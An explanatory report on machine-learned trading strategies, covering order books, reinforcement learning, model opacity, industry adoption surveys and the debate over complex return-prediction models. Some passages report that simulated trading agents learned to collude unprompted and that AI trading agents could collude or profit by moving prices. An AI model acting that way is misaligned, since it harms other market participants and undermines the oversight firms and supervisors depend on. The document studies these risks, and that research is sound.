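# Machine-learned trading strategies beyond human understanding: supervision and legal responsibility

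## What is a machine-learned trading strategy, and in what sense can it be beyond understanding?

In a machine-learned trading strategy, a computer program has worked out from data how to choose orders. Older trading programs follow rules that a person wrote. With a learned strategy, people decide what the program can observe, which orders it may send and what score it should maximise, and training determines the rest. The result may be short enough to read on a page, or it may consist of millions of numbers from which nobody can extract a reason for any particular order. People often call such strategies "beyond human understanding", but the phrase covers at least three different problems. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how markets handle orders and how programs learn.

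### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets run on an order book, according to *Profit equitably* (2021), a paper on market makers. The order book is the list of all unfilled offers to buy and sell one asset on a trading venue (a stock exchange, for example), ranked by price. Here is a small invented one:

| Side | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | €100.03 | 500 |
| Sell | €100.02 | 300 |
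| Sell | €100.01 | 200 |
| Buy | €99.99 | 200 |
| Buy | €99.98 | 400 |
| Buy | €99.97 | 600 |

Every row holds limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price or better. Each order stays in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. The best bid, the highest price anyone offers to pay, is €99.99. The best ask, the lowest price anyone will accept, is €100.01. The two-cent gap between them is the spread, and their midpoint, €100.00, is the mid-price.

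A market order trades immediately at the best prices in the book. Suppose someone sends a market order to buy 400 shares. It takes the 200 shares at €100.01 and then 200 of the 300 at €100.02, for a total of €40,006. The best ask is now €100.02 and the mid-price €100.005. That half-cent rise in the mid-price is the order's price impact. Because a large order moves the price in this way, the trader pays more per share, so traders usually split large orders into smaller ones.

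Now suppose the seller at €100.01 cancels a moment before the order arrives. The buyer then buys 300 shares at €100.02 and 100 at €100.03, paying €40,009 in total. *Studies of the limit order book around large price changes* (2009) notes that limit orders add liquidity (the supply of offers that others can trade against), while market orders and cancellations reduce it.

Limit orders can also move prices. *Limit Order Books* (2010), a survey of the research, reports one analysis in which a market order had, on average, about four times the impact of a limit order of the same size. A quarter of the impact is still substantial for an order that its owner can cancel. Spoofers rely on this impact when they place orders they intend to cancel so that others misread supply or demand.

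Many of the waiting orders come from market makers, traders who continuously offer both to buy and to sell. A market maker who buys 100 shares at €99.99 and sells them at €100.01 earns €2. If the price drops to €99.90 before the sale, the market maker loses €9. Most of the skill lies in setting quotes so that the small gains outweigh the losses, which makes market making a natural task for a learning program.

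### Forecasting a price, choosing a position, executing an order

A trading program can do any or all of these jobs. In forecasting, it might estimate from the order book that a share will rise by five cents within ten minutes. Choosing a position means setting the number of shares to hold, given that forecast, the trading costs and the firm's tolerance for loss. Execution turns that choice into orders, for example by buying 10,000 shares in a hundred pieces over an hour, each with its own price and time.

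The law makes roughly the same distinctions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which practitioners call RTS 6 and which the UK kept after Brexit, separates algorithms that decide what to buy or sell from algorithms that carry out those decisions. According to ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, a program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count as algorithmic trading, provided that the execution is not algorithmic either. Once a program sets the timing, price or quantity of an order, the trading is algorithmic, even if a person has to approve every order.

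In *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) similarly distinguished a prediction engine from a trading agent, which is a program that chooses and sends orders itself and so has to account for its own risk, profits and losses. Hall was speaking as an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to financial stability. A trader can ignore a strange forecast, but a strange order from a trading agent may be executed before anyone has looked at it.

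### Rules that people write and rules that programs learn

A hand-written strategy might be to buy 100 shares when the price falls 1% below its average over the past hour and sell them when the price returns to that average. Anyone can read this rule, object to it or work out what it will do. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) describes traditional algorithmic trading as rigid protocols like this one, which people define and put into code.

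Supervised learning replaces the rule with examples. A developer might collect a million snapshots of an order book and pair each with the mid-price ten seconds later. In each training cycle, the program predicts the later price from the snapshot, a formula (the loss function) measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers (its weights) to reduce the error.

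In a deep neural network, those weights are arranged in layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes on the result. According to Hall, a network is usually called "deep" if it has more than three layers. GPT-3, the language model behind early versions of ChatGPT, has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. Each step is easy to follow on its own, but a single output is hard to understand because it depends on all of the steps together.

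Supervised learning needs examples with known right answers. A forecast can be checked against the later price, but there is usually no known right answer for a sequence of orders, because each order changes the order book for the next one. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error instead. The program acts, receives a reward and gradually learns which actions bring the most reward over time. In trading, the reward function, which the program tries to maximise, is usually profit adjusted for risk and cost.

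Q-learning is one of the simplest methods of this kind. The program keeps a table with one estimate, Q(s,a), for each combination of a state s and an action a. After every action it updates one entry:

$$\text{new } Q(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

The state s is what the program observes at a given moment (say, 300 shares left to sell, five minutes to go, a two-cent spread), and the action a is what it does, such as selling 100 shares at once. Q(s,a) estimates the total reward, now and later, from doing a in s. The action brings an immediate reward r and leads to a new state s′, where max Q(s′,a′) is the highest estimate among the available actions a′. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, sets the weight given to later rewards.

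Suppose α = 0.1, the old value is 2, the reward is 1, γ = 0.9 and the best next value is 3. The new experience implies a value of 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so the updated entry is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 2.17. The estimate has moved a tenth of the way from 2 to 3.7. A small step is prudent because one good trade may be luck.

Because the formula includes the value of the next state, repeated visits pass credit for a late profit back to the actions that led to it. An order that loses money by itself can end up with a high value if it tends to set up a profitable position, and nobody has to program in that connection. The program does have to happen to try the right actions first, so developers add an exploration rate, a small probability that the program takes a random action instead of the one with the highest value, as *Combining Deep Learning on Order Books with Reinforcement Learning for Profitable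 Trading* (2023) explains. Learning this way takes a lot of practice. In *A simple learning agent interacting with an agent-based market model* (2022), Q-learning programs that had to trade one large order in pieces went through 1,000 simulated trading days with 430 decisions in each.

Tables work only for small problems. Dou and colleagues simulated traders whose programs use the last price, the asset's last value and its current value. With 31 price levels, 10 levels for each value and 15 possible order sizes, the table has 3,100 states and 46,500 entries. A program that tracked the volume at twenty price levels of an order book, with only ten possible sizes at each, would have 10²⁰ states. Developers therefore replace the table with a deep neural network that estimates the values or chooses the action directly, which leaves no table to look things up in. *Reinforcement Learning in Financial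 Decision Making* (2025), a review, rates one such method (deep deterministic policy gradient) highly for market making because it can pick a quote from a continuous range of prices.

### Opaque, unforeseen, unpredictable

A model is opaque when people can observe its outputs but cannot reliably state the reasons for them. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that the recipe for training a neural network is transparent, since students write the code for it in a first course. But the trained network is opaque, because its behaviour depends on more factors than anyone can survey. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) adds that the course of a particular training run can also be obscure, partly because small differences at the start may lead to quite different results. So a developer may know exactly how to produce a model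 without knowing why it makes a given prediction or why training produced that model rather than another.

A machine-learned strategy can be opaque even when the trading idea behind it is one of the oldest. Hall imagined a neural network, nicknamed Val, that replicates the work of a brilliant human economist by estimating what an asset is worth, buying when it is cheap and selling when it is expensive. Nobody could read Val's reasons off its weights. An opaque network can sometimes still be predicted. Suppose a small network has three inputs with ten levels each. The firm can feed it all 1,000 combinations and record every order it would send. The firm then knows what the network will do without knowing why. Hall observes that people predict one another in much this way, by knowing how someone reacts rather than by reading their synapses.

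An unforeseen strategy is one that a model arrives at in training and that nobody designed or expected. The simulated traders of Dou and colleagues come close to a pure case. Each program maximised only its own profit, but in markets with little random trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously, which kept profits high for all of them, although nobody had programmed them to do so. They also learned to trade aggressively after the price had strayed far from its usual level, which cut everyone's profits and so deterred any one of them from abandoning the cautious approach. The strategy is not especially opaque, however, because all of it is stored in a table, and anyone can look up the order for each of the 3,100 states once training has stopped.

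Economists had described a very similar scheme among human competitors in 1984, and Dou and colleagues proved that it could exist in their market before they ran the programs, so it was arguably not beyond human imagination. Showing that nobody programmed a strategy doesn't show that nobody would have thought of it, though evidence for the first claim is often treated as evidence for the second. Firms can also use machine learning to find an unforeseen idea and then express it in a readable form. Hall's understanding in 2024 was that some firms were already using deep learning to search for new trading signals and then building those signals into conventional, more predictable algorithms.

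Here, a model is unpredictable if nobody can check beforehand what it will do in new conditions. Models can be unpredictable in this way without machine learning. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) nearly collapsed after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. It calculated its risk using Value at Risk, a standard measure that estimates how much a portfolio could lose under ordinarily bad conditions. As Hall notes, the data behind these calculations did not go back to violent periods such as 1987. People could follow every step of the method, but the calm years in the data were a poor guide to the crisis. Including 1987 would presumably have helped, but data from past crises cannot show exactly what the next one will be like.

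In neural networks, these problems often occur together. Hall describes an experiment in which a change to a photograph of a panda, too small for people to see, led a network to classify it with great confidence as a gibbon. Hall raises the possibility that an equally small change in market prices could flip a model from "buy" to "strong sell". A person watching would then find it extremely difficult to tell whether the model had made an error or had detected something real in the prices. Hall presented this as a future risk, not as something seen in markets at the time.

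It is useful to distinguish the three because they call for different remedies, and European rules already treat them in different places. ESMA addresses opacity in a non-binding briefing, where it concludes from the duties of compliance staff that trading algorithms should be explainable. The European Commission's binding regulation requires development and testing methods that ensure an algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and continues to work effectively in stressed markets. LTCM's models would have failed a good stress test, although they would probably have passed a test of explainability.

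### Who has to understand the model

The philosopher Paul Humphreys defines a system as opaque to a particular person at a particular time if that person does not know everything relevant about it. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies this definition to AI. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises Jenna Burrell's influential account, which traces opacity to scale and complexity, lack of technical skill, and corporate or state secrecy. Scale makes a system opaque to everyone, including experts who could follow a smaller network of the same design. Secrecy and lack of skill make it opaque to some parties but not others.

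At the trading firm that runs the strategy, developers build and train the model, managers approve its use, and compliance staff check it against the rules. The European Commission's regulation requires the firm to ensure that compliance staff have at least a general understanding of how its algorithms work and stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical detail.

An outside supplier may have built the model instead, and may not want to disclose its design. ESMA holds that the firm using the model remains fully responsible for meeting the trading rules, and that its contract with the supplier must give it enough access to information to demonstrate compliance to the authorities. A broker may also let clients send orders to a venue through the broker's systems, which is called direct electronic access. The broker must then apply its own pre-trade controls (automatic checks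 that can block an order before it reaches the venue), whatever checks the client already has.

The venue operates the order book and matches orders. It sees every order and cancellation, but not the reasons for them. Supervisors are the public authorities that oversee firms and markets: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in the UK, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in the US, and national authorities in the EU, whose practices ESMA tries to make consistent. A supervisor can hire specialists if it lacks the skill to understand a strategy, and can ask for a firm's testing records if the obstacle is secrecy. Neither step helps much when the obstacle is scale, because the firm's own developers can't explain the strategy either.

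## How far do trading firms already rely on models they cannot explain?

Some trading firms were acting on patterns they could not explain as early as the 1990s, and by 2022 a few of the fastest firms used machine learning in nearly all their programs for trading shares and futures. Public evidence that firms let a neural network choose and send its own orders is much scarcer. That evidence mostly concerns programs that carry out orders somebody else has decided on, and some small experiments.

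### Signals that nobody could explain

The best-known early case is Renaissance Technologies, the American hedge fund founded by the mathematician Jim Simons. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that by 1997 the fund's researchers could not fully understand more than half of the trading signals (measurements that help predict a price) they were finding. Most similar funds dropped a signal if nobody could suggest a reason for it, but Renaissance traded on such signals if the statistics were strong enough. Its staff saw an advantage in strange signals because rivals were less likely to find them.

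According to Adam Satariano and Nishant Kumar's Bloomberg article *The Massive Hedge Fund Betting on AI* (2017), engineers at Man AHL, a London fund manager, built a machine-learning system that did well in tests, but they could not explain its trades. The firm hesitated, then let the system trade a small amount of money. By 2015 AI was earning about half the profits of one of the firm's largest funds, although it controlled only a small share of the fund's assets.

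These are journalists' accounts, based largely on what people at the firms chose to tell them, and they describe different kinds of ignorance. A researcher at Renaissance could write down the formula for a signal but couldn't say why the market followed it. Man AHL's program was opaque in a stricter sense, because its own engineers couldn't say why it had made a particular trade.

### Inside the algorithms of four Dutch firms

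In 2022 the AFM, the Dutch markets supervisor, sent questionnaires to four major high-frequency firms that trade with their own money, then interviewed their specialists. It warned that the results did not represent high-frequency trading in general. According to the AFM's *Machine Learning in Trading Algorithms*, 80–100% of these firms' algorithms for trading equities and futures had a machine-learning component. In options, the firms used machine learning more to estimate inputs such as volatility than to set prices directly.

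The interviews also showed that a firm's answer can depend on how the question is worded. A firm might answer "no" when asked whether it uses machine learning in its trading, but "yes" when asked whether its trading algorithms use the output of a machine-learning model, such as a price forecast. A survey that asks only the first question will probably undercount the firms that use machine learning.

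The firms' models predicted a price from hundreds or thousands of inputs, nearly all taken from the order book: the quantity on offer, the recent price trend, volatility, and the imbalance between buy and sell orders. Many inputs were variations on the same measurement, such as the imbalance over the last one, ten and twenty microseconds. The firms regularly updated the models' weights, so a model's behaviour could change without anyone rewriting the code.

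It is less clear how many of these models were neural networks. Hall told an audience in 2024 that the Dutch firms had mostly used linear and logistic regression. A linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, while a logistic regression turns such a sum into a probability, for example that the price will rise. But the sentence in the Dutch report is garbled. It says that firms apply models "such as linear and logistic regression to such models as neural networks", which could equally mean that the models ranged from regression to neural networks.

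A person can read every weight in a regression with a thousand inputs and still may not know why a particular input helps. The AFM points out that a firm does not need to know why, since it can add any input that improves the forecast. Zuckerman describes much the same attitude at Renaissance.

Most of the firms were not very worried about explaining their models. They argued that a supervisor should judge any algorithm by its orders, cancellations and trades, however it arrives at them. The AFM replied that when an algorithm seems to have disrupted a market, nobody can tell whether the trading was legitimate until someone explains the algorithm's behaviour. The firms' argument works for routine monitoring, where the orders are usually enough, but it is weaker after an incident, when the same orders may be consistent with both legitimate and illegitimate trading.

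### Who chooses the order

None of the four firms used reinforcement learning in its trading algorithms. People had written the code that turned a forecast into an order, and the program could send, change or cancel orders only as that code prescribed. The AFM calls this implicit machine learning. In explicit machine learning, the model picks from a list of possible actions given by the programmer.

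Suppose a program buys 100 shares whenever a neural network's forecast is at least one cent above the best ask. If the best ask is €100.01 and the forecast is €100.03, the program buys. A manager can read this hand-written rule and know that the program will never buy 200 shares at once or place an order merely to mislead others. But the manager can't explain why the forecast was €100.03 instead of €100.01, at which the program would have done nothing. The rule limits what the program can do, but the timing of its trades still depends on the unexplained forecast, and it trades too quickly for a person to step in. The AFM concedes in a footnote that one could regard the decision logic of such an algorithm as fundamentally different from that of a hand-written one.

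For this reason, the fact that the network only makes forecasts is less reassuring than it sounds. It still offers some reassurance, because a forecasting model is trained to be accurate and is not rewarded for moving the price, whereas a model trained on profit might be.

Statements from the largest firms mostly describe forecasting too. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, has said that it uses machine learning to forecast the prices of more than 50,000 financial instruments and trades on those forecasts. By 2025 it reported owning more than 25,000 graphics processors, which are used to train neural networks. A firm would be unlikely to buy that many for linear regression, so the Dutch picture from 2022 is probably out of date, at least for the biggest firms. But the number of chips shows how much training a firm can do, not whether a network or a hand-written rule sends the orders.

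The clearest public examples of learned control over orders come from execution, where a client has already decided what to buy or sell. In 2017 JPMorgan told the *Financial Times* that it was using a program called LOXM, which had learned from past and simulated trades, to carry out clients' share orders in Europe. In 2020 the Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, which uses deep reinforcement learning for the same kind of work. Such a program can't choose which shares to trade or whether to buy or sell them, but it is still a trading agent operating in a real market.

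Nasdaq, the American exchange operator, has used reinforcement learning in a still narrower role. One of its order types, the Midpoint Extended Life Order, stays hidden for a short time before it can trade at the mid-price with another order of the same type. The wait discourages very fast traders who would otherwise trade just before the price moves. Since 2020 the wait had been ten milliseconds for every stock. In September 2023 the SEC approved a version in which a model trained by reinforcement learning sets the wait for each stock, normally between 0.25 and 2.5 milliseconds. The model reviews the wait every 30 seconds using more than 140 pieces of data.

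People have fairly described this as the first AI-driven order type on an exchange, though the investor still decides whether to buy, how many shares and on what terms. The model sets one number within a fixed range, so even a very strange output could delay an order by only a few milliseconds. The approval therefore shows that a supervisor accepted a learned model within tight limits, but it is not a precedent for letting one run a trading strategy.

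### What the surveys measure

Surveys have reached many more firms than the Dutch study did, but most cover AI of every kind, including uses unrelated to trading. For *AI/ML* (2024), Coalition Greenwich asked a narrower question of buy-side traders, who place orders for asset managers and other investors. The Bank of England and the FCA have surveyed the whole UK financial sector four times, most recently in the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) and its successor of the same title (2026). Two press reports give the main results of the latest round, Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) and 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* article.

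| Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AFM, study in 2022 | Four proprietary trading firms | Machine learning in 80–100% of equity and futures algorithms |
| Coalition Greenwich, April 2024 | 90 buy-side traders in the US and Europe | 10% used AI or machine learning in equity trading; 16% planned to within a year or two; 74% had no such plans |
| Bank of England and FCA, 2024 | 118 UK financial firms | 75% used AI; another 10% planned to within three years |
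| Jakubowski, on the Bank and FCA survey of October 2026 | UK financial firms | 86% used AI |
| 凤凰网, on the same survey | About 100 UK firms that completed it | 80% had deployed AI agents; 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy |

The first two rows describe different businesses, so they don't contradict each other. High-frequency firms' profits depend on tiny differences in forecasting skill. Buy-side traders often hand their orders to a broker's algorithm and may not know whether it uses machine learning. Coalition Greenwich found that more than 85% of asset managers already used AI in some way for research and generating ideas, so the low figure reflects caution or slowness about execution rather than a general lack of interest.

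Much of the UK's rise from 75% to 86% could be chance, because the samples were roughly 100 firms, and not necessarily the same firms. The 2% with highly autonomous agents is about two firms. The firms also reported on themselves, and the totals do not separate a network that forecasts share prices from a program that summarises emails.

The best-known figure on understanding comes from the 2024 round. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. The question covered all of a firm's AI, and a firm may understand its own trading model well but a supplier's chatbot badly. The figure therefore doesn't show that firms fail to understand half of all trading models, though people sometimes quote it that way.

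The 2026 results suggest that much of the problem lies with suppliers. Third parties provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important, according to 凤凰网. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems deeply, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' assurances. Suppliers' secrecy may prevent these firms from understanding the systems as much as the mathematics does. By contrast, most of the proprietary traders in the Dutch study could inspect their own models as closely as they liked.

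### Agents built on language models

Much of the recent interest concerns AI agents. These are programs, usually built on a large language model, that plan a task and carry out its steps with some independence. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 institutions, vendors and authorities in 151 jurisdictions. According to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*, the centre found that 52% of finance firms already use agentic AI.

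Few of these agents trade. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) concluded that trading firms were using more autonomous AI mainly for research, help with coding, surveillance and other lower-risk tasks, "rather than for fully autonomous trading". Fewer than a tenth of the firms in the UK survey expected agents to execute trades within the next year. 凤凰网 reported in November that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater were among the institutions that did not let AI decide trades by itself. Later that month, Lyudvig's *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited* (2026) also found limited autonomy, although nearly half of the firms surveyed had generative AI in production.

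JPMorgan is on that list even though it announced a machine-learned execution program in 2017, which shows how ambiguous the word "decide" is. Both statements can be true if deciding a trade means choosing what to buy or sell, and executing it means choosing the individual orders. They also suggest that a firm could truthfully deny letting AI decide trades even if a neural network's forecasts triggered thousands of orders a day under a hand-written rule.

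Language models have traded real money in public, though not for a large firm. In late 2025 the start-up Nof1 gave six of them $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives without human help for about two weeks, and four lost money. One short contest in a volatile market is weak evidence of skill, and the models have improved a great deal since. But the contest did show that it is easy to connect a language model to a trading venue.

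The Bank of England says firms hold back because they find it hard to anticipate what these systems will do, to test them, and to set reliable limits on them in markets where economic relationships change quickly. The Bank expects that firms may rely on the systems more directly if they begin to beat conventional models in tests. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and others on Project Logos, a simulated market where central banks can watch language-model agents manage portfolios. Hall, who in 2024 had seen no deep trading agents in the market, warned in November 2026 that such agents could collude and amplify volatility (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

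### Why outsiders know so little

A trading signal loses value when others copy it, so firms have good reason to keep quiet about what works. Disclosing details can also expose a firm to manipulation. The AFM notes that a rival who knows which inputs drive other firms' forecasts could disturb those inputs and steer their trading.

The public evidence is therefore a skewed sample. Outsiders know how Nasdaq's model works because an American exchange has to file changes to its rules with the SEC, which publishes them. A trading firm makes no such filing when it changes its own software in the same way. Banks advertise learned execution programs because they want clients to use them, and trading firms publicise their computing power partly to attract researchers. A firm that trades only its own money has no clients to attract and may disclose nothing.

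Outsiders also cannot tell from the order book whether an order came from a neural network, a regression or a person. Supervisors can ask the firm, as the AFM did, but the published results usually leave out the details needed to answer the question. The Bank of England, for example, anonymises its survey answers and groups them by sector. So the lack of known cases in which a network runs a firm's whole strategy, from choosing positions to sending orders, is only modest evidence that there are none. This evidence is stronger for large banks, which have told journalists and supervisors that people still make those decisions, than for private trading firms, which have the most computing power per employee and the least reason to discuss their methods.

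## How does a deep-learning model find patterns that people miss?

A deep-learning model can compare millions of past cases in training, so it picks up advantages too small for people to notice and combinations too numerous for them to check. It can also fit patterns that arose by chance, and researchers disagree about how many of the published patterns are real.

### From raw data to a position

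The developer first chooses the inputs. For a forecast over a few seconds, these are usually snapshots of the order book. For a forecast over days or months, they might be past returns (percentage price changes), company data such as profits and debts, or text, which a language model can turn into numbers.

The developer then chooses the target, which is what the model will predict. Order-book models often classify the future move in the mid-price as up, down or roughly flat. Models for longer periods usually predict the return itself or rank shares from best to worst.

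A model with many weights can memorise its training data. Given twelve months of returns, a model with twelve or more weights can usually reproduce all twelve exactly, even if the returns were random. This is called overfitting, and such a model will forecast the thirteenth month badly. Developers therefore divide the data by date. They fit the weights on the earliest part, use the middle part (the validation data) to decide when to stop training and which version to keep, and test the result on the latest part. A random split would be misleading, because two snapshots taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, and one could land in the training data and the other in the test data.

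The last step is to convert the forecast into a position. The simplest method is a threshold, like the one-cent rule described earlier. In *Conditional Asset Pricing Transformer* (2026), an optimiser instead weighs each share's forecast return against its risk and puts no more than 12% of the money into any one share. Some developers skip the forecast and train the network to choose positions that maximise the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free interest rate divided by the volatility of those returns. A strategy that earns 5% a year above that rate with 10% volatility has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

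### An edge too small to notice

Suppose a model wins 50.5% of its trades, and each trade gains or loses one unit. The average profit per trade is 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01 units. After 1,000 trades the expected profit is 10 units, but the total typically varies by about 32 units in either direction (the square root of 1,000) because of luck. The trader would therefore have an overall loss at that point more than a third of the time.

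The expected profit grows in proportion to the number of trades, n, while the effect of luck grows only with its square root:

$$\frac{\text{expected profit}}{\text{typical luck}} = \frac{0.01\,n}{\sqrt{n}} = 0.01\sqrt{n}$$

The ratio reaches 2, a common minimum standard of evidence, at n = 40,000. Even then, a real edge of this size would fall short of the standard about half the time. A program can make 40,000 trades in a day, but a person who makes 20 a day would need eight years and would probably have changed methods long before then. After a million trades, the expected profit is 10,000 units and typical luck is only 1,000, so a loss is extremely unlikely.

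The calculation assumes that the trades are independent and cost nothing. A cost of 0.01 units per trade would cancel the whole edge.

### Signals that work only in combination

People also miss patterns because they tend to check signals one at a time. Suppose a share either rose or fell in the past minute, on either high or low trading volume, and a trader collects 100 cases of each combination. The numbers are invented:

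| Past minute | Volume | Price then rose | Price then fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | High | 60 | 40 |
| Rise | Low | 40 | 60 |
| Fall | High | 40 | 60 |
| Fall | Low | 60 | 40 |

The price rose in half of the 200 cases after a rise, half of the 200 after a fall, half of the 200 with high volume and half of the 200 with low volume. Either signal alone is no better than a coin toss, but anyone who combines them can be right 60% of the time.

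A linear regression on the two signals misses this pattern. If A is +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall, and B is +1 for high volume and −1 for low, the best weight for each is zero. A neural network needs only two nodes to detect it. One computes A + B and the other −A − B, and each outputs zero if its result is negative. Their outputs add up to 2 when A and B match and 0 when they differ, so the next layer can forecast a rise whenever the sum is 2.

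A person who suspected this particular pair could find the pattern by hand. But 100 signals form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and few people would check them all. Training can find a useful combination without anyone specifying it in advance.

### What the order-book models found

Real order books seem to contain patterns of this kind. The classic evidence is Sirignano and Cont's *Universal features of price formation in financial markets* (2018), which used a record of every order, trade and cancellation for about 1,000 Nasdaq shares. They trained LSTMs, neural networks that carry information forward from one observation to the next, to predict whether the next change in the mid-price would be up or down. They then tested the networks on the following three months of data.

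For most shares, a network trained on that share alone was 5 to 10 percentage points more accurate than a linear model trained on the same data. A single "universal" network trained on all the shares together did better still, and was around ten points more accurate than the linear models. Because it trained on about 500 shares, one year of data gave it roughly as many examples as 500 years of data on a single share.

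In the most surprising test, a network trained on 464 shares was tested on 25 others. It outperformed networks trained specifically on each of the 25, by 1.45 points on average. It seems to have learned something about order books in general rather than patterns specific to individual companies. Accuracy also held up in early 2017, more than 18 months after the training data ended. Accuracy was higher when the network received 5,000 past price changes, about two hours of trading, instead of 100.

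In *DeepLOB*, Zhang, Zohren and Roberts (2018) used a year of order-book data on five London shares, including Barclays and Tesco, totalling more than 134 million snapshots. Each input held the last 100 states of the book, with the price and volume at ten levels on each side. They trained their network on six months of data, validated it on three and tested it on three. The three classes were roughly equal in size, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The network was right 70% of the time at the shortest horizon (20 updates of the book) and 62% at the longest (100 updates). It did almost as well on five shares it had not trained on.

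Some of what such a network finds is old knowledge. Traders have long known that the price tends to move away from the side of the book with more shares waiting. Suppose 900 shares wait to buy at €99.99 and only 100 to sell at €100.01. A standard formula, the micro-price, weights each price by the volume on the opposite side:

$$0.9 \times 100.01 + 0.1 \times 99.99 = 100.008$$

This is above the mid-price of €100.00, which suggests the price will rise. The first layers of DeepLOB can compute the same quantity at all ten levels, and later layers can track how it changes over time. The network's advantage may therefore come more from combining a thousand versions of an old idea than from discovering a new one.

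The accuracy figures also make the model look slightly better than it is. To reduce noise, Zhang and colleagues classified price movements by comparing the average of the next k mid-prices with the average of the previous k. Suppose the mid-price was €100.00 for ten updates, then €100.02 for ten more, and stays there for the next twenty. The average of the past twenty is €100.01 and the average of the next twenty is €100.02. This may therefore count as a rise, although the price has already stopped moving and nobody can profit from it.

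Recent models are not always larger. *Event History Over Scale* (Schaurecker, Strand and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7,203 weights that reads the last 128 individual orders, cancellations and trades instead of snapshots. A snapshot shows how many shares are waiting at each price, but not the sequence of events that put them there. The model and a version twice its size were tested on Apple shares, Bank of America shares and European electricity. One of the two scored best in 11 of 12 comparisons against rivals with up to three million weights, so the sequence of events apparently mattered more than the size of the model.

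The scores fell quickly as the models predicted further ahead. For Apple, the best of their models scored 0.667 at a horizon of about half a second and 0.400 at about five seconds. The score gives equal weight to rises, falls and flat periods, and random guessing would score about 0.33 if all three were equally common. Schaurecker and colleagues warn that a live system could not achieve these exact scores, because they set the threshold for a "rise" using price changes from the whole test period.

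### The dispute over the "virtue of complexity"

Order books supply millions of examples a week, but a century of monthly stock-market returns supplies only 1,200, so the traditional advice for predicting those returns has been to use very few weights. But in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024) proved, under certain assumptions, that simple models understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more weights than observations can do better. In the lecture slides *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly (2025) advises practitioners to "use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of weights. Kelly also works at AQR, an investment firm that may use such methods.

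The paper's main experiment forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020, using 15 well-known predictors such as interest rates and dividend yields. The model mixed the predictors in random proportions and passed each mixture through a sine or cosine, which produced up to 12,000 new inputs. It then used regression to fit a weight to each input from only the previous twelve months of data. The most complex version earned a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4.

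The argument for fitting 12,000 weights to twelve monthly observations is that countless combinations of weights fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the combination with the smallest weights. Suppose the data cover only one month, with a return of 1%, and every input equalled 1 in that month. A model with one input needs a weight of 1, while a model with 100 inputs can fit the month with 100 weights of 0.01. If the inputs in a new month vary independently around zero, their contributions to the larger model's forecast largely cancel out, making it only a tenth as volatile as the one-input model's forecast. Forecasts are therefore most volatile when there are about as many weights as observations, and become less volatile as more weights are added.

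The critics mostly accept this mathematics but doubt that the model learned anything about the market. At least six papers had challenged the findings by August 2025, according to Brown (2025), in *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*. In the most detailed of those discussed here, Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, showed that with so many inputs the forecast becomes a weighted average of the past twelve returns. The weights depend on how closely the predictors in each past month, x_s, resemble the current ones, x_t:

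$$\text{similarity} \approx \exp\left(-2\,\lVert x_t - x_s\rVert^2\right)$$

A month's similarity falls from 0.82 at a squared distance of 0.1 to 0.14 at a squared distance of 1. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar months are nearly always the latest ones. The model therefore follows momentum, an old strategy of betting that recent returns will continue, and takes larger positions when the predictors have been less volatile.

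Nagel tested this by altering the returns so that rises tended to be followed by falls. A model that learned from its data should have reversed its bets, but this one kept following momentum and lost money. In another test, Nagel removed most of the predictors' information about returns but left them moving slowly, and the model performed nearly as well as before.

Other critics questioned the measurements. According to Nagel's summary of the debate, Jonathan Berk objected that nobody could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 random versions of the model. Daniel Buncic found that the benefit of complexity disappears if one averages the versions' forecasts before measuring performance. In *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model. They also argued that timing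 based on the volatility of the predictors describes the model better than momentum does, and that the challenges have "little bearing" on the original findings.

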